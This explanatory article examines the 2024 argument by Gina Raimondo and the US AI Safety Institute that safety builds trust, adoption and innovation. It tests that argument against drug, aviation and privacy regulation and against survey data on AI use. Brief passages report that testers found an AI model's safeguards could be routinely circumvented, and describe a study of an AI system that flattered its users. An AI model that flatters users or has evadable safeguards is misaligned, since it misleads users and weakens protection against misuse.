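# Gina Raimondo's argument that AI safety breeds trust, adoption and innovation

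## What Raimondo and the AI Safety Institute said in 2024

Gina Raimondo served as United States Secretary of Commerce from March 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. In 2024, Raimondo and the US AI Safety Institute, a scientific office within the Commerce Department, argued that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) would help the technology advance, because safety produces trust, trust produces adoption, and adoption produces innovation. This countered a common complaint that safety work slows AI down. The quotation usually attributed to Raimondo in May 2024 merges a sentence the institute published that month with a speech she gave in November.

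### The institute and the network

The AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023, when the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Raimondo told the delegates, in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, that the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and would develop standards and tests for the most advanced models. Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, does not name the institute. But Elizabeth Kelly, who helped draft the order and became the institute's first director, called the institute "very much a creature of it" in an August 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024).

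Kelly's staff tested models, wrote guidance for developers and did research, but they could not compel anyone to do anything. When NPR (2024) asked Raimondo on 22 May whether the institute could stop companies from doing harmful things, she said that fines or criminal penalties would need an act of Congress. The executive order did require developers of the very largest models to report the models' existence and test results. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kelly explained that those reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department.

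Pre-deployment testing therefore depended on the companies' consent. This testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its public release. In May, Raimondo told NPR that the government would test "all of the most sophisticated models" before release. In August, Kelly was still negotiating the agreements that would allow this, and by November Raimondo could name two partners, OpenAI and Anthropic.

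South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up to Bletchley, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, leaders met online on the first day, and ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent that their AI safety institutes would cooperate. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), the signatories affirmed that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". Raimondo announced the same day that the United States would help launch the resulting body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Time reported that nine countries and the European Commission took part in its first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Kelly had joked at CSIS that the network's job was to "bring the nerds together". She wanted governments to stop duplicating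 one another's research and to agree on how to measure risks, even if they disagreed about how much risk to tolerate.

### Who said what, and when

The earliest known use of the line is in the strategy the institute published on 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*, a trade-press report from that week, quotes the line and credits it to the strategy. Raimondo's own comment on the strategy, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, is much shorter and does not mention adoption.

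Kelly then used the institute's sentence unchanged, under the heading "Our belief", in her slides for a talk on 11 June. NIST published them in one file with the slides of its chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi (2024), *AI Innovation Lab*. Kelly varied the verbs in two interviews that summer. The Commerce Department published Raimondo's prepared text for the San Francisco speech as *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. Reporters in the room recorded slightly different wording, which appears in both Time and Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024).

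| Date in 2024 | Speaker or document | Words | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | The institute's strategy | "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation" | Nextgov |
| 21 May | Raimondo, press statement | "Safety fosters innovation" | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 11 June | Kelly, slides | The strategy's sentence, word for word | Tabassi |
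| 31 July | Kelly, interview | "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation" | CSIS |
| 12 August | Kelly, interview | "Safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation" | Washington AI Network |
| 20 November | Raimondo, prepared text | "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation" | Raimondo |
| 20 November | Raimondo, as reporters heard it | "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." | Time, Euronews |

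The popular quotation combines the institute's May strategy with Raimondo's November remarks in San Francisco. It is dated to the strategy but attributed to Raimondo. The phrase "accelerates innovation" comes from the strategy, and "speeds adoption" comes from her remarks.

Raimondo may also have said the line in May, but no source from that month records it. She was not in Seoul when the summit opened. *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (Henshall, 2024) describes an interview in her Washington office that day, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States when the leaders agreed their declaration. On NPR the next day, Raimondo made a similar point, saying that governments should "put a lid on the risk" so that the opportunities could develop, but she did not mention trust or adoption. She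 also spoke at an AI exposition earlier in the month, but no transcript has been found of that talk or of any remarks she may have made to the summit. Kelly's remarks at CSIS are some further evidence that Raimondo did not say the line in May. Kelly attributed to Raimondo the view that "safe innovation" was the department's goal, then gave the three steps as what the institute itself was trying to promote.

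Raimondo's position seems to have become more ambitious over the year. At Bletchley she said the administration would "manage AI's risks so that we can maximize its potential". When the institute launched a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups in early 2024, she expressed a "simultaneous commitment" to safety and innovation, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce summary. Both statements present the two goals as compatible. "Safety fosters innovation" is a causal claim, but it doesn't explain how safety has that effect. Raimondo did not explain this in her own words until November.

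### What each step claims

The argument's first step, from safety to trust, is not automatic. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, or on those who make and oversee it, whether or not that reliance is deserved. Trustworthiness means deserving it. A test by the institute could provide direct evidence only about trustworthiness, for instance by showing whether a model would help with a cyberattack. For the test to build trust, people outside the laboratory have to hear of the result and believe it.

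Kelly had at least part of an answer to this. The institute's July 2024 draft guidance encouraged developers to publish the tests they had run and the safeguards they had put in place. Gregory Allen, who interviewed her at CSIS, gave the example of a bank's chief technology officer who reads the guidance and then asks Google or Microsoft to show that they follow it before the bank puts a model in front of customers. Kelly agreed that this was the idea. This could plausibly work for large buyers, who have the staff to ask such questions, but it is much less obvious how it would work for a person choosing a chatbot. Publishing results can also reduce trust, as it might reasonably have when the American and British institutes reported in November that the safeguards of one Anthropic model could be "routinely circumvented".

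Whether safety encourages adoption may also depend on who is at risk. Allen compared AI to an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy because they would fear for their own safety. But Raimondo and Kelly put first the risks to national security and public safety, such as AI helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These would mostly harm people who are neither the maker nor the customer. A company choosing software for its accounts department has little commercial reason to prefer a model that is worse at designing pathogens. Testing for such dangers may be the most valuable thing a government institute can do, even if it does little to increase sales.

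The statements differ most in how they link trust to adoption. In the strategy, trust "provides confidence in adoption", which could be true even if nobody adopted AI any sooner. Raimondo's claim that it "speeds adoption" is about pace, so data on AI use can support or contradict it. Kelly's word in August, "enables", makes trust sound more like a precondition. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had put that version most bluntly a few weeks before the strategy came out, saying in NIST's *SCSP AI Expo for National Competitiveness* that "if we don't have trust in a new technology, we won't use it". That version is the easiest to refute, because one population that uses AI heavily while distrusting it would be enough.

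Neither Raimondo nor Kelly spelled out how wider use leads to new products. One possible reconstruction is that customers' payments fund development and users discover applications that the makers had not thought of. "Innovation" could also mean either better AI models or better uses of them. The examples in the speeches are nearly all uses. Kelly spoke to the Washington AI Network about drug discovery, carbon capture and individualised education, and Raimondo spoke about cancer drugs, reading ultrasounds and sparing teachers paperwork. But at CSIS, Kelly also used "AI innovation" to mean the rapid gain in the models' own capabilities. The argument seems stronger for applications, which need willing users almost by definition, than for models, which developers can improve for some time on investors' money, whatever the public thinks of them.

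In San Francisco, Raimondo added "We need that virtuous cycle", according to Time, a sentence that is not in her prepared text. Strictly, the three steps form a chain rather than a cycle, because none of the 2024 wordings includes a step from innovation back to safety. Kelly had used the same phrase differently in both of her summer interviews, to describe how research, testing and guidance inform one another.

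Kelly made a related argument that is easier to defend. She told Allen that industry had "a real incentive to get this right" because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. This requires only that a disaster would set the field back, not that a lack of safety is keeping people from using AI now. It also covers harm to third parties, since a catastrophe would damage the industry whoever the victims were.

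Allen asked why the government should build its own expertise if safe products sell better and accidents are ruinous, since companies would then already have enough reason to be careful. Kelly gave three reasons. The stakes were very high and the technology was moving fast; the government knew things about weapons and national security that companies did not; and laboratories and nonprofits were producing different standards when there should be a single best one. These are good reasons, but they are separate from the three-step argument, because they would justify a public institute even if safety did nothing for adoption.

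### The argument about regulation

Directly after the three steps, Raimondo's prepared text gives a second argument, that safety work "also avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation", which could stifle the industry. Neither Time nor Euronews reported this sentence, so it is unclear whether she said it aloud. Euronews did report her saying that the institute was not a regulator and was "not in the business of stifling innovation".

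This argument is addressed to companies and has nothing to do with public trust. It holds that if companies cooperate with voluntary testing now, legislators will have less reason to impose stricter rules later. That could be true even if no customer ever heard of the institute, and it would not follow from the three-step argument even if that were entirely right. The two arguments can also conflict. If people's trust depends on an authority that can keep a dangerous product off the market, heading off regulation removes a source of trust. Kelly came near this point at CSIS, where she offered airplane safety rules as a case of America leading on safety in order to fuel innovation, and then conceded that her institute's documents were "not requirements".

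Raimondo was open to legislation. She told NPR in May that "Congress needs to act", and in her November speech she objected only to overly burdensome rules. She also said in that speech that a system nobody can certify as safe should not be released. The industry was not united behind voluntary measures. According to Time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a panel at the same San Francisco meeting that testing of advanced systems should be mandatory, but urged care over how to do it.

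### Earlier versions

The claim that trust leads to adoption predates both the AI Safety Institute and the Biden administration. In February 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI that called for technical standards to reflect "Federal priorities for innovation, public trust, and public confidence". NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the plan it produced in response that August, described increasing trust in AI technologies as "a key element in accelerating their adoption for economic growth and future innovations". The plan, written under a Republican president, already contained most of the three-step argument that Raimondo made in 2024.

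In 2019 NIST listed safety as one of eight characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability and accountability. In its 2024 versions of the argument, the institute replaced that list with safety alone. This is a better slogan, but the claim is more doubtful. A hospital or a bank may hesitate to use AI mainly because it makes mistakes or because its decisions can't be explained. If trust rises after those faults are reduced, it isn't obvious that tests for dangerous capabilities are responsible.

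The 2019 drafters also included a caution that the later wordings lack. They wrote that standards that arrive before people understand a technology well enough can be unfit for their purpose and "can impede innovation", and that standards that arrive too late may never displace products already entrenched in the market.

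## Drugs, aircraft and online privacy as tests of the argument

In its May 2024 strategy, the AI Safety Institute claimed that safety had been "key to unlocking innovation" in aviation, electricity, automobiles and drug development. Older industries are a fair test of the three-step argument because economists have had time to measure the effects of some of their rules. Online privacy, which is not on the institute's list, is also a useful test because European legislators defended their privacy law with almost the same reasoning.

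Critics of regulation usually believe that it hinders innovation. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg, in *Regulation and Innovation*, trace that belief to the cost of complying with rules and the difficulty of predicting innovation. A company that spends money on compliance has less to spend on new products, and a rule written for current products may not suit later ones. The reply is that unregulated markets can also steer innovators wrongly. For example, if buyers cannot tell safe products from dangerous ones, companies earn no more by making safe ones, and a rule may restore the incentive to do so. Both points can be true, so a particular rule's net effect on innovation depends on the size of each effect.

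### What a net gain requires

Suppose that a product gains users at a steady rate from the day of its release, and that a safety check postpones the release by *d* months. *T* months after the original release date, an unchecked product would have been gaining users for *T* months and the checked one for only *T − d*. The checked product has caught up by then only if it gains users faster by the factor

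*T* / (*T* − *d*).

Over two years (*T* = 24), adoption must be about 14 percent faster to make up for a three-month delay and 33 percent faster to make up for a six-month delay. Over ten years, adoption must be only 5 percent faster to make up for a six-month delay.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product. It assumes that adoption is steady, that the check changes only the release date and the pace of adoption, and that no rival takes the market in the meantime. It also compares the number of users on a single day. If total use up to that day matters instead, the factor has to be squared, and the two-year figures rise to 31 and 78 percent. The calculation leaves out accidents that the check prevents, and including them would favour safety. It also leaves out products that never appear because the check costs too much, and most of the evidence on drugs and apps is about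 those.

### Drugs

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress imposed that rule after an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 required companies to show through well-controlled clinical trials that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had explicitly approved it. The amendments also gave the FDA control over trials on human subjects and over prescription drug advertising.

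The amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. But the United States never approved thalidomide. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency's reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused the application under the 1938 law, largely because the company had no data on long-term toxicity. The older safety rule therefore kept the drug off the American market, and the 1962 amendments mainly added a requirement to prove efficacy. Much of the dispute about drug regulation and innovation is thus about the cost of proving that a drug works rather than that it is safe.

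New drugs became much rarer after 1962. A 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, whose figures are reproduced in a Stanford University lecture handout, counted new chemical entities, or compounds never sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand, using measures such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He attributed the whole gap between the model's forecast for later years and the actual number to the amendments. By this method, they accounted for all of the decline.

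To check whether the missing drugs would have been useful, Peltzman looked at how hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had judged new drugs. He concluded that fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was about the same as that of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago.

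The FDA's figure is far higher. In a review that was still not quite complete in 1984, it judged about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. Both figures may be right, because the FDA counted all new drugs, while Peltzman counted only new compounds. In the years before the amendments, new combinations of old compounds and other minor variations outnumbered new compounds by about seven to one. The amendments may have removed many ineffective drugs and also deprived patients of some good ones.

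The weakest part of Peltzman's study is its inference that the amendments caused the decline in new drugs that followed them. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), pointed out that his model left out other changes on the supply side. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, or better toxicology might have made testing more expensive whatever the law required. The economist Stanley Lebergott offered another explanation, telling a Senate committee that thalidomide itself had made patients, doctors and companies warier of new drugs, and that fewer would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". If Lebergott was right, part of the decline supports the institute's three-step argument, since an unsafe product had reduced trust and innovation fell as a result.

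Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Thalidomide had hit Britain directly, and British companies drew on the same science as American ones, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. They counted the new compounds that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

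| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues used the British trend to represent everything other than regulation, and estimated that the amendments had multiplied the average cost of a new compound by between 1.8 and 2.3. That effect is large, but it accounts for only somewhat more than a third of the total increase in cost, whereas Peltzman had blamed the amendments for the whole decline in new drugs. The last row of the table adds some support for an effect of regulation, because British productivity dropped by more than half around when Britain tightened its own law.

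The comparison does not resolve an objection from the economic historian Peter Temin, who argued that the amendments took effect gradually and so could not have caused a drop in the early 1960s, when most of the American fall occurred. The FDA's average approval time, on admittedly crude data, was still seven months in 1962 and reached 27 months only after 1967. The comparison's baseline also covers only two years.

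Britain also comes closer to testing the effect of safety rules alone, because in 1963 it introduced safety reviews before sale without requiring proof of efficacy. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant break in British research productivity at that point. With only eleven years of data, they could easily have missed one, and the central estimate in one version of their analysis was a fall of roughly 30 percent. Still, the American experience before 1962 also suggests that companies can keep innovating under safety rules. They were introducing about 40 new compounds a year, more than a decade after a safety requirement took effect.

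### Does approval create demand?

The most serious reply to Peltzman concerns demand for new drugs rather than the cost of supplying them. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that approval helps drug companies as well as burdening them, because it certifies quality that buyers could not judge themselves. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and one who suffers a side effect years later may never connect it with the drug. Even a doctor sees too few cases to know. Economists call such products credence goods. The economist George Akerlof had shown, using second-hand cars as an example, that when only the seller knows the quality, buyers will pay no more than an average price. Sellers of good products then leave the market, and the bad products, or "lemons", remain.

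Katz compares approval to a university degree, which shortens a career but can raise lifetime earnings. Katz credits the political scientist Daniel Carpenter as one of the few earlier scholars to notice this benefit of regulation. Carpenter makes a related argument that approval gives doctors and patients the confidence to use drugs they could not assess themselves.

Katz's history complicates the three-step argument. Before federal regulation, the American market was full of worthless medicines, and the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated in 1905 that the public would spend some $75 million on them that year. Adoption was high, and people evidently trusted these products enough to take them. But the products did not deserve that trust, and a company with a medicine that worked had trouble standing out. So certification might encourage innovation by moving customers from bad products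 to good ones, without increasing overall use.

Katz presents this as an agenda for research and does not measure the effect, but sales figures collected by Grabowski and colleagues allow a rough check. New compounds launched between 1957 and 1961 sold an average of $1.7 million a year each in their first three years. Those launched between 1967 and 1971, which had passed a stricter test, sold $3.2 million. The whole prescription market more than doubled over the same decade, however, so the average new compound's share of it fell from about 0.09 percent to 0.07 percent. The combined share of new compounds fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent. Greater trust may have helped the whole market grow, as may higher incomes and public health insurance. These figures give no sign that each new drug spread faster relative to the rest of the market, let alone fast enough to make up for the fall in the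 number of new drugs.

There is little direct evidence on trust. The FDA credits the amendments with "a heightened sense of confidence in the reliability of pharmaceuticals", but it administers them itself, and it made the claim in an anniversary display without a survey to support it.

The long-run record is more favorable to the amendments. Katz cites figures showing that approvals recovered to an average of 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, with the efficacy requirement still in place. By then companies had adapted to the rules, and molecular biology had opened up new lines of research. Congress also reduced the delay without lowering the standard. From 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times had grown by 20 months by the late 1960s. Under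 the break-even formula, a drug delayed that long would have to be adopted six times as fast to catch up within two years, or 20 percent faster to catch up within ten. Part of that delay came from how many reviewers the government was willing to pay for.

Delay causes a further harm that the formula omits. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) found very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, and noted that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's control. A safety check can therefore lead people to use less safe products while they wait.

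Regulation might also reward innovators because approval requirements keep out competitors, including makers of cheap copies after a patent has expired. A company can profit from this even if regulation doesn't make patients trust its drugs more, so high profits under regulation are weak evidence for the three-step argument.

### Aviation

The American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules because its leaders believed that commercial flying could not reach its potential until the government set and enforced them. In the early 1920s no federal law required a pilot to hold a licence or an aircraft to pass an inspection, and many pilots made a living from stunts and joyrides in surplus military planes. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department, then under Herbert Hoover, responsible for safety standards, and the department began to license pilots, certify aircraft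 and enforce traffic rules.

Plane crashes are public and obvious, but passengers struggle to tell beforehand which airlines are careful, so one airline's crash frightens away another's customers. A careful airline could not solve this by being more careful, so it needed a rule that bound its competitors and had a commercial reason to want one. This is probably the best historical support for the institute's claim, because the people who stood to gain from adoption judged that distrust was holding it back.

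It is harder to say how much the rules contributed. Air travel grew quickly in the late 1920s, but the government was also paying private carriers to fly the mail, and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 set off a craze for aviation. Besides imposing safety standards, the 1926 act put the department in charge of the lighted airways and navigation aids that companies needed to fly at night.

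### Online privacy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. The preamble, which gives the reasons for the law, applies the three-step argument to privacy in Recital 7, which refers to the importance of "creating the trust that will allow the digital economy to develop".

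Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied one part of that economy in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. Before GDPR took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter. In the quarter when it took effect, 600,000 did, and within a year the store had lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent.

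The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of about 3 percent, so their loss mattered little. The new apps that were never released may have mattered more. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future hits along with marginal projects. Using a model of consumer demand, the researchers estimated that the benefit users get from apps would eventually fall by about a third. That estimate leaves out any value of privacy that users do not notice. The gain in privacy looks modest on their measure. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterwards, and part of that decline had begun earlier.

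The study has no control group. The law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is, and Janßen and colleagues looked for a region it had not affected but found none. In the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in each of six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia. They took the similar rates as a sign of how far the law reached, but similar rates would also be likely if the law had little to do with the disappearances.

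In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), the computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns proposed that Google's own policies caused the decline. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and Kollnig and Binns argued that in 2018 it carried out the first large removal of apps in the Play Store's ten-year history. The decline began in late March, almost two months before the law took effect, with a loss of 116,654 apps in one day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to have caused the loss of a third of its apps.

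These objections seriously weaken the finding about apps that disappeared. They weaken the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that new arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Their survey of 650 German developers also supports some effect, since one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had already developed. The true effect on new apps is probably negative, but the drop could be well under 47 percent because the app business might have been slowing down anyway.

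Neither side measured trust. The apps launched after the law attracted 45 percent less use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier generations had. If the law had made people more willing to try apps, heavier use might have made up for the smaller number of them. Janßen and colleagues mention studies in which the customers who remained after the law became more valuable to companies, by enough to offset the loss of others. That could reflect greater trust, but it could equally mean that the people who most disliked tracking had opted out. Kollnig and Binns report that app downloads rose by about 16 percent between late 2017 and late 2018. If they are right about the clear-out, people downloaded more apps while a private company was removing the bad ones, although downloads might well have grown without the removals.

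### Why the outcomes differed

Certification helps most where buyers cannot judge quality themselves, as with drugs and apps. But the FDA decides whether to approve a drug before it goes on sale, so patients can infer that a drug in a pharmacy has passed. European privacy regulators mostly act after a violation, so users can infer very little about whether an app obeys the law from its presence in a store. They see a consent notice, which is a request for trust but gives no grounds for it. The AI Safety Institute was in a similar position to the privacy regulators because its tests were voluntary.

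Compliance costs burden some products more than others. A successful drug earns enough under patent to pay for years of trials. Most apps are free and have few users, so even a modest legal bill can exceed everything an app will ever earn. Fixed costs do the most harm where innovation consists of many cheap attempts, few of which succeed. By this reasoning, a testing requirement would burden a small company building an app much more than a laboratory that already spends heavily on training a large model.

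The argument also depends on who gets hurt. Airline passengers and patients bear the danger themselves, so they have reason to pay for assurance, and companies have reason to provide it. Cars, which were on the institute's list, carry risks to both drivers and strangers. Drivers will pay for better brakes, but few would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s because federal emission limits left them little choice. The gravest risks from AI are more like those from exhaust, since they fall largely on people other than the customer.

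## American use of AI chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Surveys have measured both trust in and use of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which was not the case for the drugs and apps, and experiments have tested what makes people trust an AI system. Most of this evidence dates from after Raimondo and the institute made their case, and it allows a more direct test of the three-step argument.

### Testing and trust

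Honest testing can lower trust, as a joint report by the American and British institutes shows. The report came out the day before Raimondo's San Francisco speech and described weak safeguards in an Anthropic model. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic had received the findings before it released the model four weeks earlier. The institutes called the results preliminary and noted that they matched earlier research on other AI systems. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described "significant shortcomings" in the model in *Bio risks and broken guardrails* and said they showed how important the institute's work was.

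The report gave anyone who had assumed that the safeguards worked a reason to trust the model less. But it did not make the model more dangerous, and testing may have made later models safer, so people's trust can fall even as models become more trustworthy. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits both governments' testers with findings that helped it improve its defences against misuse. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but the claim is plausible.

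Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, say the aim is trust that matches what a system deserves. Too little trust leads people to refuse a useful system, and too much leads them to rely on it when they shouldn't. If honest testing brings trust closer to what a product deserves, it will increase adoption only where people had underrated the product. Many people seem to overrate AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66 percent rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56 percent make mistakes at work because of AI, according to headline figures reprinted in The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

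Candid warnings also lower trust slightly. The experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) involved 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Labels disclosing the flattery reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by about as much, but had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced them.

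### Experiments on certification

In some experiments, certifying AI systems as trustworthy makes people more willing to use them. In the largest of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), 846 people, recruited to resemble the British population, rated fictional AI systems for tasks such as screening job applications or recommending music. People who saw a label stating that experts had certified the system as trustworthy rated their intention to use it at 4.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.40 among people who saw no label. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, was similar for high-stakes and low-stakes systems.

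All participants then rated their intention to use a second, uncertified system. Those who had just seen a certified system rated it at 3.03, and the others at 3.32. So nearly half of the certified system's gain came at the expense of the uncertified one. Certified AI might therefore spread partly by taking customers from uncertified rivals, as approved drugs may have done. The experiment may exaggerate the loss, because participants were told explicitly that the second system had not received a label, whereas ordinary shoppers might not notice that a label was missing. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found that people placed an intermediate level of trust in products without a data-security label.

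Tausch and colleagues found that certification had no significant effect on people's trust in an automated financial adviser or on how much they invested through it. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group got a human adviser, and the other three got an automated one. The first of these three received no assurance about the system. The second was told that TÜV, a testing organisation best known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified it, and the third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average sums invested were about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000, differences that could easily be due to chance. Participants' trust changed substantially when they then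 learned whether the investment had made or lost money.

The two experiments may have produced different results because participants read different descriptions of certification. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the system worked correctly, whereas the British label carried no such caveat. If that explains the difference, certificates may be most effective when people overestimate what they cover.

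The best American evidence comes from medicine and is more encouraging for Raimondo's argument. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. FDA approval of the AI raised the chance that people chose a visit by 11 percentage points. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known private hospital group, had the same effect, and the presence of a clinician raised the chance by 18 points. Performance mattered most, with an AI better than a specialist gaining 33 points over one worse than a general practitioner. Because every visit involved AI, the experiment did not test whether approval would win over people who avoid AI altogether.

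Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels for a heart-monitoring app on 340 American patients. Information about regulatory approval, performance, oversight by a doctor and the benefit over usual care increased trust and intention to use the app, with odds ratios between 1.47 and 1.73. Information about managing safety risks had less influence, but every label described some plan for auditing errors, so the study compared one plan with another.

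Approval from a familiar authority thus seems to build some trust, and evidence that a product works well builds more. The AI Safety Institute could offer little of either because it was new and tested mainly for dangers, not everyday performance.

### Use without confidence

Americans have adopted chatbots quickly while remaining pessimistic about AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in August 2024. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. The new wording should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real increase may be larger.

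In the same survey, 63 percent said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Only 16 percent expected it to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one. A poll that summer by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, similarly found that daily chatbot use had risen from 6 to 11 percent in two years, yet 52 percent expected AI to do more harm than good.

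| Group, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Expect positive effect on society | Expect negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 49% | 16% | 40% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 30% | 24% |

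Gottfried and colleagues' figures by age seem to count against Raimondo's argument, because the youngest adults use chatbots most and are the most negative about AI. But upper-income and Asian adults also use chatbots heavily, and they view AI more positively. Age and income also affect use for reasons unrelated to trust, such as having a desk job, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of trust.

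Survey questions about AI can measure different kinds of trust. Someone can trust a chatbot to rewrite an email but doubt that its maker will keep the conversation private and expect AI to put other people out of work. Using it for the email strictly requires only the first kind of trust, and not much of it, because the user can read the result before sending it. Pew's figures are strong evidence against the idea that people must have confidence in AI's effect on society before they will use it, but they are compatible with the idea that people must trust a tool for the task at hand.

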